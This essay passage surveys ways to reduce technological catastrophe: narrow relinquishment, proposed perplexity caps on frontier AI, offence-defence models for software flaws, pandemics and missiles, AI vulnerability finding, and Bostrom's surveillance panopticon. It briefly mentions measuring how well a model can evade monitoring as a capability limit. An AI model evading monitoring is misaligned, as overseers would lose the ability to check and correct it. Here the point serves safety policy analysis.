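Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development. He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

He supports giving up particular lines of work. His best example is laser enrichment of uranium, which might let a country make bomb fuel with less energy and in a smaller building. That would weaken the main barrier to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth the risk. He would also avoid work on biological weapons and on ways for one person to change the world's climate, and he would have researchers think twice before speeding up machines that make DNA. He argues that even if all of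 these will exist one day, it helps if the protective technologies come first.

Companies are still developing laser enrichment. Global Laser Enrichment, an Australian-Canadian joint venture, completed a large demonstration in North Carolina in 2025 and wants to build a commercial plant. The American government has kept much of the method secret, so outsiders cannot easily copy it. Still, laser enrichment is one of the clearest proposed candidates for relinquishment, and the prospect of modest profits has been enough to keep companies working on it.

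Narrow limits depend on knowing which lines of work are dangerous, and Ćirković hopes his map of possible technologies would show this. He thinks technology should be easier to map than art or abstract science because engineers develop it in steps they can explain and justify. To make the map, he would combine existing forecasting methods such as expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations. Some researchers have already used mathematical methods to rank future aerospace technologies, even with vague information and conflicting goals.

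Ćirković expects the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map. He answers that experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them, and that sceptics bear the burden of proof. This is a weak answer, because many projects that experts called impossible have still not been done. Ranking aircraft technologies is also much easier than finding a weapon that nobody has thought of.

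Szilard's own search suggests how precise such mapping can be. For five years he knew roughly what he was looking for, an element that would release more neutrons than it absorbed, and he tested various elements without getting as far as uranium. Even after others discovered fission, Joliot and Bohr thought a practical bomb unlikely. A map drawn in 1938 might have marked the right region as dangerous and still have been wrong about the element, the method and the date. It would have justified a plan for secrecy before the race began, which Szilard never managed to arrange, but it would not have shown which experiment to ban.

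### Limits on frontier AI

Leading AI companies have begun to propose limits on themselves. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development when necessary, and Anthropic called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

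Such a limit needs a number, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before companies train it to reason and carry out tasks, so lower is better. If the model gives each actual next piece of text a probability q, its "loss" is the average of −log q, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Each company would promise not to go below a certain value until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the help this gave to competitors.

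Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own figures and some objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Kaplan adds that a company could change a model's measured loss by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. A cap on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

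Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap would miss. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time at 52 per cent of the speed of the best models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress, and it might achieve less because companies would move their effort to whatever the cap left out. Even so, halving the pace would double the time to prepare for each new level of capability. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

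An agreement would be easier to reach because the leading AI developers are a few American companies. Training the largest models also takes data centres that are hard to hide. But Chinese developers are only some months behind, so a limit that held for years would have to include them.

Limits on frontier AI do much worse on verification. Companies now measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Inspectors could count chips, but they could not easily detect a training method that gets more from the same chips. Cheating could bring enormous financial and military gains, particularly if a slightly better model helps its owner build the next one. Frontier AI also has no good substitute. Older models and specialized systems can do much useful work, but a company that stops at a limit while its rivals continue may lose its customers. By these four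 tests, limiting frontier AI looks harder than phasing out CFCs and possibly harder than limiting nuclear weapons. Clearer evidence of danger could still change what companies and states think they have to gain.

Governments have so far agreed on little. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The agreement may spread useful habits, but it is so vague that it would be hard to say a signatory had broken it.

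Competition law is another obstacle. Courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to produce less as a crime against their customers, and a shared pause could look similar. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

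As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's plan would have each company adopt the common limits individually. This might reduce the legal risk, but a court could still conclude that the companies had coordinated. CFC makers mostly avoided this problem because governments set the limits for them.

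## Whether defence can keep up with attack

If norms and treaties fail to keep a dangerous technology from an attacker, people may still be able to detect, block or survive the attack. But the defence may not be ready in time. In 2002 Bostrom argued that a destructive nanobot seemed considerably easier to develop than an active shield like the one Drexler had proposed. He therefore expected a period of vulnerability during which people would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands.

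Bostrom did not calculate how much harder a shield would be to build than a replicator, but it is plausible that the replicator would come first, as he expected. A replicator only has to work somewhere with enough food, while a shield has to work everywhere, against designs its builders may never have seen. He also doubted that a shield would end the danger, since one that could stop a terrorist's small release might not stop a state's arsenal.

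He was no more confident about biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the mice it infected. It also killed half of the vaccinated mice, so an existing defence failed half the time.

The risk from a new weapon depends heavily on how long it exists before there is a defence against it. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year during that gap, a ten-year gap carries a risk of about 18 per cent and a five-year gap about 10 per cent. People can shorten the gap by delaying the weapon or by developing the defence faster.

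### What decides the balance

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for land war as what the attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent on its forces. If an army needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one and favours the defender.

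For the weapons that matter here, whether defence can keep up with attack depends on more than cost. Speed matters because even a cheap vaccine can't help people who have already died. Coverage matters because an attacker can choose the weakest point. The balance also depends on how much failure the defender can tolerate. A bank can absorb one successful theft in 100, but if one self-copying machine in 100 gets past a planet's defences, everything may still be lost.

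*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) shows how much speed can matter when one breach is enough. It compares how fast defenders detect an intruder with how fast the intruder gets past each layer of defence. In a simple version, an intruder faces ten layers and has an even chance of getting through each one before the defenders notice. The chance of passing all ten is about one in 1,000. If the defenders take twice as long to notice, the intruder gets through each layer two times in three, and the chance of passing all ten rises to about one in 58. The defenders would need 17 layers to restore the original odds. With ten, attackers would have an even chance of a breach after about 40 attempts, compared with about 700 before.

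Defenders can partly control how fast a cyberattack moves. They can slow down large transfers of data, lock accounts or require a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often choose to move slowly anyway, to avoid setting off an alarm. None of this helps much against a biological virus spreading through a population, because these controls work on computer systems.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many meanings of "offense-defense balance", including cost, damage, difficulty and the temptation to attack, and so suggests that an overall verdict on whether attack or defence is ahead may not be useful. It recommends trying to shift the balance towards defence whatever the answer. That is sensible general advice, but anyone deciding whether to release a particular tool still has to judge whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

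### Building the shield first

To shorten the period of vulnerability, Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which would be much less dangerous if many countries got them after somebody had built an effective missile shield.

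Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed something similar in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration. He wanted inventors to focus on technologies that make people safer without putting one authority in charge, such as air filtering, vaccines, secure software and better ways to check information. His emphasis differs from Bostrom's because he is wary of giving governments or companies the power to slow everyone else down.

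Buterin is a leading advocate of accelerating defensive technology, but he thinks it might need help from other measures. In a follow-up in January 2025, he also supported making developers and users of AI liable for harm. If liability proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's supply of large-scale computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

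Both versions assume that people can tell protective technology from dangerous technology. This is easy with an air filter, which is hard to hurt anyone with. It is much harder with a program that finds flaws in software, since a programmer can use it to fix them and a criminal to exploit them. Nielsen also describes what he calls dominant recipes for ruin, which would defeat any plausible defence. If there were a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, for example, people could protect themselves only by not pursuing that branch of science. He considers this example implausible, but thinks an easily made replicator that nobody could stop is a real possibility.

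### Who pays for safety

Differential development also needs somebody to pay for protective technologies. Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make them profitable. Markets do supply a lot of safety when danger is immediate, visible and borne by the customer. After the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, suffered several fatal crashes in the 1950s, its sales never recovered and rival manufacturers studied what had gone wrong. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years.

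Markets do much worse when the harm comes late, is hard to see or falls on somebody else. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. This made customers safer, but for decades nobody knew that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Defence against a pandemic has a similar problem, because a company that cleans the air in its offices also protects its workers' families and neighbours, who don't pay for it.

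Economists usually propose a tax equal to the harm. Nielsen considers such a tax for AI but doubts anyone could set the rate. Officials have struggled even with carbon dioxide, whose effects are much better understood. American estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide went from roughly $50 under President Obama to less than $10 under President Trump and over $200 under President Biden. The right tax on a model that might help someone end civilization would be enormous or zero, depending on whether the danger was real.

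Nielsen's favourite precedent is fire. Building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspectors and fire brigades make the surroundings safer, while nobody tries to make matches that can't burn a house down. He puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. The study he cites includes losses from fires in its total, so spending on protection was somewhat lower, but still several times the losses. Society makes people pay for the fire code even though many dislike it.

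Nielsen thinks people could protect buildings against disease in the same way. The investor and researcher Carl Shulman seems to have been the first to notice that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, with both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. Nielsen concludes that a rich society could afford to make its buildings much safer if it were frightened enough.

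The comparison shows that such protection is affordable, but not that people will pay for it in time. Cities adopted strict fire codes after major fires, as London did after the Great Fire of 1666. American fire departments still attend more than a million fires a year, which gives insurers and inspectors plenty of evidence about what works. Unlike a fire, an attacker might also seek out the one building without sprinklers.

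### When both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attack and defence can shift even when both sides get better tools. For example, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless, because an invader can walk round it, but a wall along the whole border may be very hard to pass. Doubling the spending can therefore much more than double the protection. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans came through Belgium.

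Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of land war works in the same way. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at one point to break through. When both armies are small, the attacker can mass its troops opposite a thinly held stretch, so growth on both sides at first makes breakthroughs larger. But only so many soldiers can fight usefully in one place. Once the defender has that many everywhere, no gaps remain and further growth favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they expect it wherever full coverage makes a point safe and the defender can cover every point.

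Software flaws are their other example. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender fixes what it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 9, because neither side finds much. At p = 0.5 it is 25, and at p = 0.9 it is 9 again, because the defender finds almost everything. Better tools for both sides help the attacker until each can find half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

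The model leaves out two opposing effects. Programmers keep adding flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than new ones appear. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. A 2017 RAND study of one stockpile of secret flaws estimated that outsiders found only about 6 per cent of them in a year, so the overlap was small then. AI may have increased it. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, described cases in which maintainers seemed to have fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. In one, the security company AISLE had found and fixed the flaw first.

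An average of 9 flaws is also far from safe if the attacker needs only one. Even if both sides find 99 flaws in 100, there is a 63 per cent chance that the attacker has found at least one that the defender missed. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, each side would have to find 999 in 1,000. Security engineers therefore use several layers of defence and keep backups, so that a single flaw is not enough to cause a disaster.

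The assumption that matters most in 2026 is that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a share f of them in time, the attacker can use 100 × p × (1 − fp) flaws.

| Share of found flaws the defender fixes | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 30 | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 48 | 82 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the turning point comes at p = 0.5. If it fixes only a fraction f of them, the turning point comes later, at p = 1/(2f). If it fixes half or fewer, the turning point never comes, and every improvement in finding flaws helps the attacker. An organization in that position would gain more from repairing flaws faster than from getting better at finding them.

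### What happened to software in 2026

AI has become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser during a two-week collaboration with Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025.

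Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Epoch AI, a research organization that looked at flaws reported by 21 major companies and projects, says only that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it.

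Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. This is reassuring in one way, because most of the new discoveries have not led to attacks. But the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the same share implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

The best public evidence on repairs comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April so that security researchers could find and fix flaws with its strongest models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866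 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. In the two months since VulnCheck's previous count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its overall total and 15 fixes to the ledger.

Anthropic (2026) reports a higher figure on its own dashboard, 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), this figure is higher because it includes every case in which maintainers have released a repair, even if the ledger does not yet mark the flaw as fixed. By this measure, maintainers have fixed about 12 per cent of reported flaws. That is twice the share in May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Over the same months, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

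Putting 12 per cent into the table as f would be a mistake. Many of the reports are recent, and a maintainer may still fix them before any attacker finds the same flaw. The ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Many of the reports are also wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. He confirmed six as low severity and had not yet settled the other nine. As of November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

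VulnCheck overstates its case when it treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "duplicate" is a flaw that Anthropic had listed twice, so the duplicates don't show how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws.

Both sides agree about the bottleneck, though. Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report. By October its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent some unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which moves the checking to people who may already have too much work. KIberblick runs its own much smaller AI search, in which people check every finding and show how to reproduce it before a maintainer sees it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers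 have fixed 80 per cent of them. Maintainers can evidently keep up when the reports are few and good, but nobody has yet shown that they can at Glasswing's scale.

A patch protects a computer only once somebody installs it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real harm comes from publicly known flaws that only some users have patched. The credit-rating company Moody's found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that the largest technology firms will invest in the best defences and warns about the organizations that lag behind. A hospital that installs no patches gets no benefit from programmers' tools for fixing flaws, however good, while its attackers still benefit from their own tools. The evidence of 2026 is therefore consistent with finding flaws having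 outpaced repairing them. This imbalance has not yet produced a catastrophe, and software defenders can usually learn from an attack and restore what they lost.

### Defences against disease

Defence is harder in biology than in software, because a company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight but nobody can protect a billion people that fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that some fields, including biotechnology, may favour attack even when defenders have the better AI. For example, a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

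Vaccines may arrive too late to stop a fast-spreading disease. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days, but even that could be too slow. If infections double every three days and nothing slows them, one case becomes about a million in 60 days and about 100 million in 80, and everyone is infected before day 100.

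Early detection leaves more time for other measures. In the same example, an alarm at 10,000 infections comes about 20 days sooner than one at a million. Suppose people respond to the alarm by staying apart, so that infections double only every 30 days, and a vaccine arrives 100 days after the alarm. By then the outbreak would have reached about 100,000 infections with the early alarm and 10 million with the late one.

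Health agencies usually test for particular germs, which does not help them find one that nobody expects. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or pooled nasal swabs, so it can also reveal a new virus. In 2025 Simon Grimm and colleagues estimated that its sensitivity in sewage would vary greatly from virus to virus. A respiratory virus may leave little trace there. Detection matters most for what Anjali Gopal and colleagues, writing in 2023, called a "stealth" pandemic, in which a disease spreads widely, as HIV did, before its victims fall seriously ill.

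A respirator works immediately if people own one and know when to put it on. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued for stockpiling reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters. He thinks simple physical barriers are the part of biodefence where the defender has the advantage. At an assumed price of $20 each, one for every American would cost about $7 billion, roughly 2 per cent of what Nielsen says the country spends on fire safety in a year.

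To stop an epidemic with an R₀ of 10, more than 90 per cent of people must use respirators or vaccines, even if the protection is perfect. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine. A respirator still protects its wearer when others go without, so a smaller stockpile could keep power stations, farms and hospitals running.

Cleaning indoor air requires much less effort from the public. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light protect everybody in a room, including people who do not know there is an outbreak. In a 2022 experiment, lamps emitting far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates the skin, removed about 98 per cent of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber within minutes. Results in everyday settings have been weaker so far. In 2025 Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues reported a randomized trial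 of conventional germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9 per cent lower with the lamps, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although a secondary analysis found a clearer fall of 12 per cent. The lamps treated shared spaces, and residents could still infect one another elsewhere.

| Defence | Speed | Coverage | Cost | Works against an unknown germ? |
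|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Days to weeks, once enough people are infected | A few sites can watch a large population | Low per person | Yes, with metagenomic sequencing, but it only gives a warning |
| Vaccines | 326 days in 2020; the target is 100 | Everyone who can get a dose and accepts it | Moderate, plus factories that must stand ready | Rarely |
| Respirators | Immediate, if people already have them | Only people who wear them | Low per person | Yes, if it spreads through the air |
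| Clean indoor air | Always on | Everyone in a treated building | High at first, because owners must refit buildings | Yes, if it spreads through the air |

Respirators and filters catch particles by size, and ultraviolet light damages genetic material, so all three work without anyone knowing the threat in advance. Someone designing a germ can change the proteins that a vaccine targets much more easily than the germ's size or the fragility of its genetic material. These physical defences should also work on airborne mirror bacteria, since filtering does not depend on the handedness of molecules and ultraviolet light damages both forms. They would do nothing about mirror bacteria in soil or food, and a determined attacker could choose a germ that spreads through water or insects. But the attacker could no longer rely on spread through the air, which is one of the hardest routes to block by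 other means.

Building owners also have a reason to pay for clean air, because it might reduce colds and influenza every winter and so could give them some return even if no engineered pandemic ever came. Vaccines against unknown diseases depend much more on governments, which can withdraw their support. In August 2025 the United States cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to redesign.

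### Why nuclear weapons are still hard to stop

Missile defence has received far more money than clean air, with poor results. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that the United States had spent more than $400 billion on it since 1957 without developing a system that had proved effective against a realistic long-range missile attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why more spending on both sides may not help. If an attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors spread evenly among them, and each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, the expected number of missiles that get through is

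A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose P is one half and the defender fires four interceptors at each missile, so that one missile in 16 gets through. Out of ten missiles, about 0.6 would get through on average, and the defender has a slightly better than even chance of stopping them all. If both sides build ten times as many, the average rises to about six, and the chance of stopping all 100 missiles is less than one in 600. To bring the average back to 0.6, the defender would need more than 700 interceptors, 18 times the original 40. Unlike an army on a border, the defender probably cannot fill every gap, because interceptors packed closely enough to do so would get in one another's way.

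In practice, the defender is worse off than the formula suggests. The formula treats interceptor failures as independent, but one design fault could make them all miss. In space a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so the attacker can add cheap decoys and force the defender to waste interceptors on them. Hitting a missile while its engines are still burning avoids the decoys but leaves only a few minutes to act. Interceptors could be based on satellites, but satellites in low orbit keep moving away from the launch site, so the defender might need a thousand or more to have a single interceptor in range at the right moment. An attacker could also bypass the defences by sending a bomb by ship.

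A failure rate that would be excellent for a vaccine is disastrous for a defence against nuclear weapons, since one warhead can destroy the centre of a city. Shelters can save people from fallout, and stored food can help survivors, but neither will protect people near the explosion.

A partly effective shield may also make war more likely. It might fail against a full attack but stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first, which would make striking first more tempting. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this argument in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and in 2025 announced a new plan to put interceptors in orbit.

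## Mass surveillance and world government

When no defence can stop a weapon, the remaining option is to stop people from using it. Bostrom considered secrecy, control of materials, deterrence, more careful risk assessment and attempts to change people's motives, and found that each works against only some black balls. He concluded that general protection would require both extremely reliable preventive policing and strong global governance, which the semi-anarchic default condition lacks.

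Mass surveillance and world government would each cover dangers that the other misses. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass and metal, an agreement between governments would not stop a lone attacker, but police who watched everybody might. Yet perfect policing inside every country would not prevent war between two governments that each feared a first strike from the other. Bostrom thinks it could even make such conflicts worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. A world authority could order both governments to disarm and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, or keep its own arsenal in case anyone cheated.

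Preventing some dangers would require both mass surveillance and some form of world government. If one person could make a pathogen that killed billions, every state would have to police its people closely enough to prevent it, and some would refuse. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it is well run and refuses only because its constitution protects privacy. Somebody would have to compel it to comply, and Bostrom writes that, in theory, either a single dominant superpower or a formal world government could do this.

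Bostrom presents this as one reason for surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He gives no verdict on the overall balance, and deliberately omits most of the downsides because he considers them well known. He does briefly mention that despots could use such powers to prevent rebellion, that people who feel watched may become conformist, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

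### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Anyone who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and programs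 monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom wrote that if the price of monitoring fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He did not estimate the actual cost. The claim holds today, since $140 each for 8 billion people is about $1.1 trillion, a little over 0.9 per cent of a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019 the share would have been about 1.2 per cent, so the claim was wrong then unless he was adjusting GDP for price differences between countries. He also expected savings on police, courts and prisons.

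The cost would be above the average share of output in the poorest countries, where output per person is less than $500 a year and $140 would take more than a quarter of it. This creates a political problem, because richer countries would have to pay for the cameras there and would probably want to control them.

The $140 figure for running the system looks too low for now, but not absurd. At Google's 2025 list prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, analysing one still image every ten seconds would cost about $80 per person per year, and analysing every second of sound about $300. The tags, data transmission and staff would be extra. But a government could save money by not analysing periods of silence or sleep, and AI prices have been falling quickly.

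AI matters here mainly because it replaces human surveillance staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees for about 16 million people, or one for every 180, plus a larger number of informants. If the panopticon's software referred each person to an officer once a month, and each check took five minutes, the whole world would need about 4 million full-time officers, or one for every 2,000 people.

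### What AI can already do

Software can now recognise faces in a crowd very accurately. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3 million faces with live facial recognition and reported ten false alerts. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that for two years a private network of more than 200 cameras had been sending the New Orleans police automatic alerts about people on a watch list.

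AI can also identify people by connecting scattered information. In February 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that language models could often identify the person behind an anonymous online account from what that person had written. In their best result, the models identified 68 per cent of the accounts, and nine in ten of the names they gave were correct. Older automatic methods identified almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

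Governments have shown interest in using AI for mass surveillance. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design systems for large-scale social media monitoring. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026 was partly about the company's refusal to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

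Governments can already collect and link large amounts of data about many people. But nobody has shown that software can tell from video that someone is preparing a mass-casualty attack, and there is very little footage of real preparations to train or test it on.

### Catching a plotter in time

Bostrom acknowledges that interception would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from lawful behaviour. With easy nukes, somebody who had metal, glass and a battery at home might need only a few minutes, and the police often take longer than that to arrive. A pathogen takes weeks or months to make, which leaves time to act, but the preparations would be much harder to recognise. A camera in a laboratory mostly shows people moving small amounts of clear liquid between tubes, whether they are making a vaccine or a weapon.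 Electronic records showed that Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, had spent unusually long nights in his laboratory before the letters went out. But growing anthrax for vaccine tests was his job, and investigators took years to see the records as evidence against him.

Existing mass surveillance has a poor record against terrorism. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The panopticon might do better, because a camera around everyone's neck would reveal far more than phone records do.

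It would also have to search a very large population for very few people. Suppose a share q of people are plotters, and that in a year the system flags a plotter with probability d and an innocent person with probability f. When q is small, the number of innocent people flagged for every plotter caught is about

f / (d × q).

Bostrom finds it plausible that one person in a million is a plotter, which would mean 8,000 plotters in the world. A system that flags 99 per cent of them would catch 7,920.

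| Chance of wrongly flagging an innocent person in a year | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, that would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners, and the system would have to be accurate enough to match the third row of the table. The London cameras gave about one false alert per 300,000 faces. At that error rate, a panopticon that judged each person once a day would wrongly flag about one innocent person in 800 each year, or more than 1,000 for every plotter caught. It would also have to judge intentions, which is much harder than matching a face to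 a photograph.

A second check would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the system flags 8 million innocent people, and officers then clear 999 in 1,000 of them while wrongly dismissing one plotter in 100. That leaves about 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 plotters, a ratio many courts could handle. False alarms are therefore not a decisive objection if the checks are accurate and their errors are independent.

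The plotters who get through, about 160 in this example, are a bigger problem. If each destroyed a city, civilization might just survive, but if each could release a pathogen that killed billions, the system would have failed. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000 plotters, the system's chance of missing any one of them could be no more than about one in 76,000.

Some people would probably escape surveillance. A nuclear-armed state could refuse to join, and forcing it to join might start the kind of war that a world authority is supposed to prevent. Governments that did join would want to exempt their leaders, soldiers and weapons laboratory staff, who include many of the people best able to cause a catastrophe.

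Bostrom thinks the system would take many years to set up, while a newly published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous even if nobody intended to switch it fully on.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

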